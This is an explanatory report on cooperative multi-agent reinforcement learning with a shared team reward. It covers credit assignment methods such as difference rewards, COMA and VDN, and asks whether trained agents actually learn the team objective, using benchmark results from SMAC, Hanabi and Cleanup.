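# Shared Team Reward in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Agents Learn the Team Objective

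## One reward for many learners

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do one task together. Each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, but a single number scores the whole group, and training adjusts every agent to raise that number. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this number the team reward and mention self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and factories as possible uses of this kind of learning.

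The cooperative navigation task in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) is a small example. Agents move on a flat surface and must cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) used three agents and three landmarks. At each step, an agent receives 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and its two teammates. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version with five actions (left, right, up, down, stay), in which the landmarks are placed at random each episode and an episode ends after 25 steps.

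The score at each step is

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − c

where d₁ is the distance from landmark 1 to whichever agent is nearest, d₂ and d₃ are the same for the other landmarks, and c counts collisions. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) gives the distance part in this form. Suppose the nearest agents are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 away and two agents have just collided. The reward is −2.7, and all three agents receive it, including the one that sat still on its landmark and had no part in the collision.

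### The parts of the problem

An agent's *observation* is what reaches it at one step, and its history is the record of its observations and actions so far. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the history into an action or into probabilities over actions. The *joint policy* is the policies of all agents taken together, as a rule for the whole group's actions. Since each agent chooses alone, the probability of a joint action is a product:

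π(a₁, a₂, a₃ | h₁, h₂, h₃) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃)

The agents cannot coordinate their choices through a shared random draw. If two agents stand midway between the last two free landmarks and each picks one at random, they pick the same one half the time. A fixed convention, such as "agent 1 goes left", prevents this.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *value function* gives the expected return from a given point onward if the agents follow their joint policy. One agent's policy has a value only in combination with its teammates' policies, because whether heading for landmark 2 helps the team depends on where the others go.

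The standard model for agents that share a reward is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it as a set of agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's actions and observations, the probabilities of each next state and observation, one reward function for all agents, and a time horizon or discount factor. A solution is a joint policy in which each agent uses only its own history. Finding the best one is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed in the worst cases grows doubly exponentially.

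Amato also separates the agent from the algorithm that trains it. The algorithm receives the reward and uses it to compare and adjust policies. The policies take histories as input and still work when nobody computes a reward. So in the standard model, no agent receives a statement of the team's objective, and any information an agent has about that objective comes from training.

### Three ways to train a team

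One option is to treat the team as a single agent. A central controller receives every agent's observations and chooses a joint action, so it can coordinate the agents directly and be trained with any single-agent method. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, three agents have 5³ = 125 joint actions and eight have 5⁸ = 390,625. The number of joint histories grows in the same way. A controller that picks actions for eight agents one at a time compares only 8 × 5 = 40 options, but each choice then depends on the earlier ones, and every agent needs a working connection to the controller for as long as the team operates. Sunehag and colleagues also found that centralized training failed even on simple two-player tasks, where one agent did the work and the other stayed lazy.

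Fully independent learning is the opposite extreme. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, its own actions and the team reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. With eight agents, there are eight learning problems with five actions each. However, the environment each agent faces changes as its teammates learn. An agent may learn that landmark 2 is usually free, and then a teammate's policy changes and landmark 2 is usually taken. Lowe and colleagues point out that this also makes stored experience unreliable, because the same action in the same state can now lead to a different result. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns a score for each of its actions. According to Amato, it is still an open question under what assumptions this method converges, and to what. Independent policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities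 directly, reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, provided that all agents update at the same time and on the same data. Despite these problems, independent learners can do well in practice.

Most current methods lie in between. In *centralized training with decentralized execution* (CTDE), training may use every agent's information, but once deployed, each agent acts on its own observations. The main reason this helps, given by Lowe and colleagues, is that for an algorithm that receives every agent's actions as input, the environment stays the same even while the policies change. Training usually runs in a simulator, where such information is easy to obtain. After training, the landmark team consists of three separate networks with 14 inputs each, and anything else the algorithm used is no longer used. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he includes in it any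 information or coordination that is available during learning but not afterwards.

Unlike a central controller, three separate networks are not a single decision-maker by construction, so we have to observe their behavior to find out whether they act like one.

*Parameter sharing* means that the agents use the same neural network, which learns from the experience of all of them. Each agent later runs its own copy. The copies still behave differently because each has its own history, and designers often add an index identifying the agent. Without an index, two agents that swapped histories would also swap actions. Adding one means the shared network can hold a different role for each agent. Amato classes parameter sharing as a form of CTDE because the shared network is a central component during training. Parameter sharing also affects what one can conclude from inspecting a single agent's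 network, because under full sharing the weights contain what training produced for the whole team, including roles that this agent never plays.

### The testbeds

Four testbeds recur in the literature:

- The multi-particle environments (MPE) are small two-dimensional tasks, cooperative navigation among them, in which agents move around and in some cases send each other messages.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), from Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, has 14 battles from the game StarCraft II in which each allied unit is a separate agent with a limited field of view, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy.
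- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everybody's cards except their own and have to help each other through hints and plays.
- Overcooked puts cooks in a shared kitchen, where the team scores by preparing and delivering dishes.

SMAC's default reward is based on damage to enemy units and kills, plus a bonus for winning the battle, but researchers report the share of battles won. In this report, the team objective is to maximize the expected return from the team reward. Win rate is a separate measure that usually rises and falls with that return.

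### Two questions, and what would count as an answer

The first question about a team trained in this way is whether its joint policy behaves like a single optimizer. It does so to the degree that two conditions hold:

- no joint change of policy would raise the team's expected return, given what the agents can observe;
- when one part of the team or one circumstance changes, the rest adjust so as to serve the same objective.

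The word "joint" in the first condition matters because a team can fall short of its optimum even when no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Such a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each cross the field to the landmark nearest the other agent. If only agent 1 switches to its own nearest landmark, the two agents share one landmark and leave another uncovered, so neither gains by switching alone. If both switch, the team does better. The proviso about observations means that the team is compared with the best that three agents with separate views could do, which may be less than a controller that sees everything could achieve. In large tasks nobody can compute that best result. Finding a better joint policy shows that a team has not reached its optimum, but failing to find one proves little.

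Testing the second condition requires an intervention. The experimenter can replace or disable a teammate, or move a landmark, and then measure how much of the lost return the other agents recover.

The second question concerns the agents one at a time: whether each has come to encode the team objective, or only a narrow routine that served it during training. An agent encodes the objective if

- information about the objective can be read from the agent's internal state;
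- altering that state alters the agent's behaviour accordingly;
- the agent still serves the objective in situations where its usual routine does not.

In the landmark task, the relevant information would include which landmarks lack an agent and how far away the nearest agent is. Researchers usually look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. Matiisen and colleagues used one to predict which landmark a teammate would end up on. Using the first hidden layer, the probe was right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance, and it was more accurate than when using the raw observations. This result covers only teammates' destinations, which are one part of the team objective.

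The second test is needed because a network can also contain information that doesn't affect the agent's behavior. If an experimenter edits the internal activity so that it represents landmark 1 as the empty one, the agent should go to landmark 1. The third test separates an objective from a habit. An agent that always goes to landmark 3 and an agent that goes to whichever landmark is empty behave the same as long as landmark 3 is the empty one.

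A team's performance may not show whether its agents have learned the team objective. Three agents with rigid routines may reach the team optimum in an unchanging environment even if none of them encodes anything about the team. Agents that all encode the objective may still collide because they learned different conventions about who goes where.

### Why a rising team score settles neither question

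A team score averages performance over the situations the agents encountered with the partners they had. A rising score means that the current joint policy does better in those situations than the earlier one did. The two questions above concern joint policies the team has not tried, changes that have not happened, and the inner workings of one agent, so a rising score does not answer them. A low score does not answer them either, because agents that all pursue the team objective can still score poorly if their observations are poor.

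In one training run that Matiisen and colleagues describe in detail, the three agents covered all the landmarks in 48 percent of episodes, and agent 3 was on landmark 3 in 99 percent of those successes. The researchers then replaced its two teammates with scripted agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The new team covered all the landmarks 78 percent of the time when landmark 3 was left free, but only 5 percent when landmark 1 was free and 2 percent when landmark 2 was. Missing information does not explain the failure, because agent 3 could observe the positions of both partners and all the landmarks. The other training runs showed a similar pattern. This suggests that agent 3 had learned to go to a particular landmark rather than to whichever one was free, which could not be seen from the team's score with its original partners.

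In SMAC, agents can sometimes win without observing the battle. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, with no information about friends or enemies. These blind policies did significantly worse than normal ones overall, but they matched them in several scenarios, and blind training failed to produce a good policy in only four of the 14. A memorized sequence of moves can work well because each SMAC scenario starts with the same units in the same positions. If the start and the course of events are fully deterministic, such a sequence can even be the team optimum. It would then meet the first condition for a single optimizer but fail the second as soon as anything changed. Ellis and colleagues' new version of the benchmark randomizes the units and their starting positions, and blind policies no longer learn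 successfully there.

A wider audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It examined 37 scenarios, including versions of all four testbeds. The researchers trained networks with memory and networks that react only to the current observation, under matched conditions, and compared the returns. Only 43 percent of the scenarios needed memory for a high return. In the rest, a high return is not evidence that the agents infer hidden facts from what they saw earlier. Those agents may still coordinate, because an agent that can see its teammates now may not need to remember them. The multi-particle tasks came out best, with memory helping in all three that the researchers studied closely, though it helped least in cooperative navigation.

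Agents usually learn Hanabi by self-play, playing with copies of themselves or the teammates they train with, and they can reach excellent scores. However, agents from different kinds of self-play training do not play well together, as *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes, because there are many good styles of play and they are incompatible. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, therefore sets two tasks. In one, the players learn a fixed policy together. In the other, which the paper expected to be harder, an agent has to play with unknown partners after only a few games of interaction.

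## Working out which agent earned the reward

A training algorithm that receives only the team reward has no direct measure of each agent's contribution. If the landmark team's reward rises from −2.7 to −2.4, any of the three agents may have moved closer to a landmark. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team reward.

Even a single learning agent must work out which of its past actions led to a reward. A team must work this out and, at the same time, determine which agents earned the reward. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), most research on dividing a reward among teammates deals with tasks that give frequent rewards. Researchers understand much less about tasks whose only reward comes at the end of an episode.

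### Why larger teams need more experience

Suppose that n agents share a score and that each agent's part of the work adds a random amount to it, independently, with standard deviation σ. Agent 1 has to find out whether action A is better than action B. It tries each action m times and compares the two average scores. The variance of a single score is nσ², so the variance of the difference between the averages is 2nσ²/m. If the true difference is δ, and we want δ to be twice the standard deviation of the estimate, agent 1 needs

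m = 8nσ²/δ²

tries of each action. With σ = δ = 1, that is 8 tries for an agent on its own, 80 in a team of ten and 800 in a team of 100. Dividing the score by n does not help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. The agents can at least use the same trials, since each one can test its actions while the others test theirs, but this simultaneous testing is itself a source of noise.

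Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that learning from a shared score is slow even without noise. In their example, each agent acts once, choosing between a right action that gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one that gives 0, and the algorithm sees only the average reward over all agents. With 100 agents, it has to find 100 right actions, but each trial returns one of only 101 possible scores, which is less than 7 bits of information.

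The proof counts possibilities. After m trials, there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ different series of scores, so an algorithm without randomness can arrive at no more than that many joint policies. Any one joint policy is close to optimal for only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of right answers. In the worst case, an algorithm that is to come within 0.05 of the best average therefore needs at least

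m ≥ (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n + 1)

trials, and a similar argument covers algorithms that use randomness. The bound is 7 trials for 100 agents, 348 for 10,000 and about 2,780 for 100,000. Bagnell and Ng mention a city with 100,000 traffic lights, which might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. That figure leaves out the constant and the logarithm. With them, the guaranteed minimum is 2,780 days, which is still more than seven years.

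This bound applies to every algorithm that learns from the team score alone, including a central controller and methods that correctly assume the score is a sum of individual parts.

If the algorithm receives each agent's own reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng prove this for teams in which each agent directly influences only a few neighbors, those neighbors are known, and exploration covers all the local situations. In their simulation with noisy rewards and up to 400 agents, the right action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. The algorithm that received individual rewards needed far fewer trials than the one that had to estimate them from the total.

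However, many cooperative tasks have no individual rewards, and where they do exist, training agents on them can hurt the team. In Checkers, a grid game used by Sunehag and colleagues, a wall of lemons separates two players from the apples. The first player earns the team 10 points for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the second earns 1 and −1. The second player should clear the lemons and leave the apples to the first, but rewarding it only for what it collects itself would teach it to take apples and avoid lemons.

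### What agents learn from misplaced credit

An agent that learns from the team reward also gets credit for what its teammates did. Sunehag and colleagues call the reward spurious when it comes from teammate behavior the agent cannot observe. Suppose an agent in the landmark task moves left just as a teammate reaches the last free landmark. The reward rises, and training makes the agent more likely to move left. Over many episodes such coincidences average out, as long as the teammates keep behaving the same way.

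But in the team of 100, the other 99 agents are also learning, so their policies change while an agent tries each action 800 times. Averaging over a long period mixes in results from teammates who now behave differently, while averaging over a short period gives too few samples to overcome the noise. Learning can also fail in small teams. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which independent Q-learners failed at a game with two agents and three actions each because they could not distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

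A *lazy agent* learns to do little because its exploration lowers the team reward, or because a teammate already earns that reward. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the first case with an example from Hausknecht (2016), a two-player soccer team that learns from the number of goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30 percent of its shots and the weaker one with 10 percent. Each time the weaker player shoots in place of its teammate, the team loses 0.2 goals on average. Training therefore makes the weaker player shoot less often, and without practice it does not improve. The credit is accurate, since the team does better at that moment when the weaker player holds back, but the team loses a second scorer it might have had later.

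A learner that controls both players can have the same problem. Sunehag and colleagues found that their centralized learner often left one player idle. Their explanation is that once one player has a useful policy, the other's exploration interferes with it. This learner had information about what both players were doing, although the players' small fields of view may have contributed to the problem.

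The researchers ran each method ten times on each of seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes. The centralized learner and the independent learners both did much worse than VDN, a method that learns a separate score for each agent. But VDN did not always prevent laziness. In Fetch, where agents carry objects back to a drop point, one of two VDN agents with separate networks became lazy on the map with a single narrow corridor. Agents that shared one network avoided this, probably because what one learned was available to the other.

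### Comparing the score with what would have happened otherwise

A more direct remedy is to ask what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trace this idea to Wolpert and Tumer (2002). Let z stand for everything the team did and G(z) for the team's score. The *difference reward* of agent i is

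Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default).

The landmark team in the earlier example has distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, one collision and a reward of −2.7. The default for each agent here is to be absent from the field.

- Agent 1 is 0.2 from landmark 1. Without it, the nearest agent to that landmark would be 1.4 away, and the score would be −(1.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) − 1 = −3.9. Its difference reward is −2.7 − (−3.9) = +1.2.
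- Agent 2 is 0.5 from landmark 2 and has collided with agent 3, which is 0.6 from the same landmark. Without agent 2, the score would be −(0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0) = −1.8. Its difference reward is −2.7 − (−1.8) = −0.9.

Both agents received −2.7 under the team reward. Now agent 1 has an incentive to stay where it is and agent 2 to move.

The difference reward stays aligned with the team score because the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i did. If agent i switches from action a to action b while the others' actions stay the same, then

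Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a),

so an action that raises the agent's own reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

It is less noisy because much of the teammates' contribution appears in both terms and cancels. If G is a sum of separate parts, one for each agent, their whole contribution cancels, and the number of tries agent 1 needs no longer depends on the size of the team. If the agents' contributions interact, some of the noise remains. In the landmark task, agent 1's reward of +1.2 still depends on how far away the next agent is.

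The cancellation also requires the counterfactual to contain the same random events as the real episode. If the simulator draws new ones, the noise from the two runs adds up and Dᵢ has twice the variance of G. Foerster and colleagues point out that some simple simulators can return to any state and replay events exactly, but StarCraft and the real world cannot.

Even with a suitable simulator, each agent needs its own counterfactual, so a team of n agents needs n extra evaluations of the score. In Bagnell and Ng's example, if every agent tries its non-default action, one trial and n counterfactual scores reveal all the right actions. This does not contradict their bound, because the algorithm still evaluates the score n + 1 times. But only one of those evaluations is a real trial, which matters when a trial takes a day of city traffic.

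Someone also has to choose the default, and Foerster and colleagues say that in many applications it is unclear what to choose. Any fixed default preserves the alignment, but a poor one leaves more noise. Other researchers have replaced the simulator with a learned estimate of the score, but they still need a default.

Foerster and colleagues define the difference reward for the reward of a single step, which can assign credit wrongly in tasks with many steps. In Checkers, the less sensitive player gets −1 for clearing a lemon. When its teammate later collects an apple, the apple counts in both terms of the difference and cancels, so the less sensitive player gets 0. Adding up these rewards over the episode would teach it to leave the lemons alone, although clearing one can gain the team 9 points. The player gets the right credit only if G is the score of the whole episode and the counterfactual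 follows the consequences of leaving the lemon in place.

### Fair shares and useful signals

A difference reward measures what the team would lose without one agent, and the agents' difference rewards may not add up to the team's score. If two agents must both push to open a gate worth 10 points, each has a difference reward of 10. If either agent could open the gate alone but both push, each has a difference reward of 0, although the team would lose 10 points if both stopped.

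The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide a coalition's gains among its members. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all possible joining orders, and the shares always add up to the total gain. When both agents must push, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each gets 5 on average. When either would be enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each again gets 5.

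However, a fair share can be a poor learning signal. Suppose agent 2 is holding one end of a heavy box. Agent 1 can carry a light box alone for 6 points or lift the other end of the heavy box for 10. The light box adds 6 points whether agent 1 joins first or second, so its Shapley value is 6. The heavy box adds 0 if agent 1 joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. An agent that maximizes its own Shapley value picks the light box, and the team gets 6 points instead of 10. Difference rewards would favor the heavy box, because agent 1 would receive 10 for it and 6 for the light box.

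The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with team size, because it requires the score of every possible subset of the team. Three agents have 8 subsets, and 20 agents have more than a million.

### COMA: learning the counterfactual

Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, estimates the counterfactual with a neural network, so it needs neither extra simulations nor a default action. Training repeats the following steps:

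1. The agents play with their current policies, and the algorithm records what happens.
2. A *central critic*, which sees the whole team's information and exists only for training, learns to estimate Q(s, u), the expected return if the team takes joint action u in state s and then continues with its current policies.
3. For each agent in turn, the critic estimates this return for every action the agent could have taken, while the teammates' actions stay fixed.
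4. The algorithm averages these estimates, weighted by the probabilities that the agent's own policy gives to the actions. The result is the *counterfactual baseline*.
5. The estimate for the action actually taken, minus the baseline, is the agent's *advantage*. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, and the critic estimates that they are worth 10 and 4. The baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and the advantages are +3 and −3. If a teammate explores and makes a mistake that loses the team 5 points whatever this agent does, the two actions are worth 5 and −1, the baseline falls to 2, and the advantages are still +3 and −3. A method that compared the result with a fixed expectation of 7 for this state would give the better action an advantage of 5 − 7 = −2 and discourage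 it because of the teammate's mistake.

The corrections shrink as the agent learns. If it picks the better action 90 percent of the time, the baseline in the original example is 9.4 and the better action's advantage is only +0.6. Foerster and colleagues give this shrinking as a reason training was more stable with COMA than with a central critic that estimates only the value of the state.

The baseline does not change what the team learns to maximize. For a given state and given actions of the teammates, it is the same number b whichever action the agent takes, so its expected contribution to the change in the policy is

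Σ π(u) ∇log π(u) × b = b × ∇Σ π(u) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the action probabilities always add up to 1. On average, the agents therefore follow the same gradient of the team's expected return as they would without the baseline, only with less noise. Under the usual assumptions for such methods, including an accurate enough critic, this leads to a local optimum. Better credit does not by itself lead the team out of a local optimum that is far below the best joint policy.

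COMA also keeps the critic's output small as the number of agents grows. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. With eight agents that have five actions each, it needs five outputs instead of one for each of the 390,625 joint actions.

### The StarCraft results and COMA's later role

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles before the SMAC benchmark existed. Each unit was a separate agent that could see only as far as it could shoot. The team reward at each step was the damage dealt minus half the damage taken, plus 10 points for each kill. A victory added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. The researchers ran each method 35 times. The table gives the percentage of battles won at the end of training.

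| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons, 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Independent critics (better of two versions) | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Central critic without the counterfactual baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA, average | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| COMA, best agents | 98 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The third row shows a version that learned the value of joint actions as COMA does but subtracted the overall value of the state instead of a counterfactual baseline. Comparing it with the neighboring rows separates the effect of the central critic from that of the counterfactual baseline. In three of the four scenarios, most of the improvement over independent critics came from centralizing the critic. The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence intervals with and without it overlap in all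 scenarios except the wraiths. In the mixed battle of dragoons and zealots, COMA's average was below that of a simple rule under which units advance and concentrate their fire. The paper's claim that COMA competes with central controllers that have a full view of the battlefield rests on COMA's best agents, which won 65 percent of the mixed battles, compared with 90 percent for the best central controller.

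Today, COMA mostly serves as a baseline in tests of other methods. In the original paper, Foerster and colleagues noted that central critics become harder to train as teams grow, and they wanted versions that need less data. COMA's critic learns only from games the agents play with their current policies, so the algorithm cannot reuse old games.

The method also depends heavily on estimates for actions the agent did not take. If the critic in the example above wrongly estimated the worse action at 12, the baseline would be 11 and the better action would get an advantage of −1. Such errors are most likely for combinations of actions the team has rarely tried. Many researchers now prefer methods that learn a score for each agent, or central critics that estimate only the value of the state.

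### Help that the teammate cannot see

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) shows how credit methods can fail when one agent can't see that the other has helped it. Two agents share a small grid world with two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1.0 once both doors are open, so the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other has already used it and left it behind. The reward is only partly shared, but the best policy is the same for both agents, and an agent loses no reward by giving up the key once its door is open.

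Early in training, agents struggle to learn the value of dropping the key. Suppose an untrained teammate finds and uses the dropped key in 2 percent of episodes. Dropping it is then worth 0.02 on average, but an agent that drops the key before opening its own door risks losing 0.5. Until both agents can open doors, they mainly learn to hold on to the key.

The researchers tested nine algorithms, with ten runs each and tuned settings, and gave all the agents networks with memory. These included

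- COMA;
- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which learn a score for each agent and combine the scores during training;
- MAPPO, which trains agents with a central critic and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that limits how far a policy changes in one update;
- IPPO, which uses PPO without a central critic;
- a plain policy-gradient method, in which each agent learns independently.

All of the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents dropped the key less often than random agents and also became poor at opening their own doors. MAPPO and IPPO agents still earned their individual rewards.

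Malenfant and Richards then changed what the agents could observe. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not help. The plain policy-gradient agents improved when told which action they had just taken, and opened both doors much more often than random agents. With this information, an agent could use its memory to connect the final reward with its own earlier decision to drop the key. COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed, and so did the other agents trained with PPO.

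The researchers suspect that in methods with shared value estimates, noise from agents that had earned nothing obscured the useful signal. They leave open why the PPO agents failed, but suggest that PPO's limit on policy changes may be part of the problem. In this task, it is also hard to separate problems with credit assignment from problems with exploration. A counterfactual comparison between keeping and dropping the key can favor dropping it only if the critic has been trained on enough episodes in which the teammate then opened its door.

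The successful agents varied widely from run to run. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by correcting the policy gradient to account for how the collective reward depends on a teammate that is also learning. The version that worked best uses only the agent's own policy, but it requires a reward that separates into individual and collective parts, and an agent that receives a single team score does not have that separation.

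### When partial sharing earned more than full sharing

If sharing a reward widely makes credit hard to assign, agents might do better when fewer of them share it. Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, tested this in a game called Cleanup. Six agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Radke compared agents that kept their own rewards with agents that shared rewards equally in teams of two, three or six.

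Teams of two and teams of three both earned 33 percent more than the group in which all six agents shared reward. In most runs with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. When the group was split into smaller teams, two agents cleaned and four picked, which was enough to keep the apples growing.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, had proposed a finer way to adjust the sharing. An agent's *credo* is a set of three weights that add up to 1:

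Rᵢ = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × average of all agents

In Radke's Cleanup experiments, six agents were split into three teams of two. When they shared rewards fully with the whole group (ω = 1), two of the six picked apples. Raising the weight on each agent's own reward from 0 to 0.2 led four to pick apples, and the group earned 33 percent more reward. Agents that put a high weight on their two-agent team's reward did similarly well.

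The gain did not appear in Radke's other main test, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 30 agents met in random pairs and chose whether to cooperate. When cooperation brought a large enough benefit, smaller teams earned about as much as the fully sharing group. In this game, the group does best if everyone cooperates, so the agents have no roles to divide.

The Cleanup result suggests that a team with a shared reward does not always behave like a single optimizer. The six agents with full sharing all learned from the group's average reward, but they earned a lower average than agents whose reward was shared less widely. The better division of labor was also available to them, and their reward would have been higher under it. Their joint policy was therefore not the team optimum, and the shortfall came from learning rather than from the reward.

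*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a few teammates can help learning and many can hurt it. In its simplest example, an agent that visits one place makes a reward r available at another, but earns nothing for the visit itself. If a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment, the visitor in a team of n receives at least r/n, which makes the useful visit easier to learn. Adding teammates makes this more likely, but it also means that agents are rewarded for actions that did not help produce the reward.

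They measure this with the information that an action a in situation s carries about the return Z:

I(s, a) = D_KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) )

Here, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much knowing the action changes the expected distribution of returns. By their definition, a task gives agents too little information to learn from if this quantity is close to zero on average or hardly varies between actions. If every action brings a similar share of everyone's rewards, an agent has little basis for preferring one action over another.

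Radke found signs of this in trained agents. In a small test environment, pairs coordinated well, but in larger teams the learned values of the available actions were closer together, even after adjusting for the size of the rewards. In Cleanup, agents in larger teams chose their actions more randomly and earned less. Teams of four developed specialized cleaners, while agents on a team of six settled into overlapping roles.

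Cleanup and the prisoner's dilemma both give agents individual rewards that can conflict with the group's interests. A designer who has only a team score has no individual rewards to mix in. When individual rewards are available, giving them too much weight brings back the problem that sharing rewards was meant to solve. When each of the six Cleanup agents kept its own apples, five relied on a single cleaner and few apples grew.

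## Splitting the team's value among agents: VDN, QMIX and their successors

COMA's critic evaluates joint actions, which makes it harder to train as the team grows. In *value decomposition*, each agent learns a score, called its *individual utility*, for each of its own actions. During training, the algorithm combines the utilities of the chosen actions into one estimate of the team's return, written Q_tot. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest utility, and the combining step is no longer needed.

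The methods differ mainly in how they combine the utilities. VDN (value-decomposition networks) adds them. QMIX passes them through a small neural network. Later methods allow more complicated relations between the utilities and the team's value.

### One update in VDN

VDN assumes that a sum can approximate the team's value:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's history and aᵢ is its action. Training applies ordinary Q-learning to the sum. For a team of two agents and a discount factor of 0.9, one update could look like this:

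1. The algorithm takes a recorded step from memory. It contains both agents' histories and actions, the team reward of 1, and what the agents observed next.
2. It adds the utilities of the two actions: 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0.
3. It computes a target from the team reward and the best utilities at the next step, which are 2.5 and 3.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × (2.5 + 3.5) = 6.4.
4. The difference between the target and the estimate, 6.4 − 5.0 = 1.4, is the *temporal-difference error*.
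5. The algorithm changes both agents' networks so that the error shrinks.

The loss L = ½(target − Q_tot)² has derivative −(target − Q_tot) = −1.4 with respect to each utility, because each enters the sum with a factor of 1. Both utilities therefore get the same correction. If they are stored in lookup tables and the step size is 0.1, they rise to 2.14 and 3.14, and the new estimate is 5.28.

Training distinguishes between the agents only over many updates. Suppose the error is usually positive when agent 1 goes left and negative when it goes right, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1's utility for going left then keeps rising, while the corrections to agent 2's utilities are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) describes VDN as giving each agent credit according to how well its state and action predict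 the team's return. The teammates' utilities can account for the part of the return that is noise to an independent learner.

Separate choices maximize the sum because no term contains another agent's action:

max (Q₁ + Q₂) = max Q₁ + max Q₂

Eight agents with five actions each compare 40 utilities instead of 390,625 joint actions. The algorithm uses the same shortcut in step 3. Unlike COMA, it can learn from earlier games. However, the agents maximize the sum of their utilities, which may be a poor estimate of the team's actual return.

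### What a utility measures

Agent 1's utility of 2.0 need not be a prediction that agent 1 will earn 2 points. Sunehag and colleagues state that they do not constrain the utilities to be action values for any specific reward. If we add 10 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtract 10 from all of agent 2's, the sum stays the same, and so do the errors and the agents' choices. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *QMIX* that a utility does not by itself estimate an expected return.

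Even so, utilities can look like individual goals. In Fetch, the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the utilities of two trained agents over time. Each agent's utility mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, and agent 2's utility spiked shortly before one of its deliveries. Training never rewarded agent 2 for its own deliveries in particular, although an observer could conclude that it had learned to value them. The utilities split this way because each agent's observations predict its own deliveries better than its teammate's.

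The existence of an individual reward that fits an agent's utilities is no evidence that the agent pursues that reward, because we can construct one for any set of action scores. We take each action's score and subtract the discounted best score expected at the next step.

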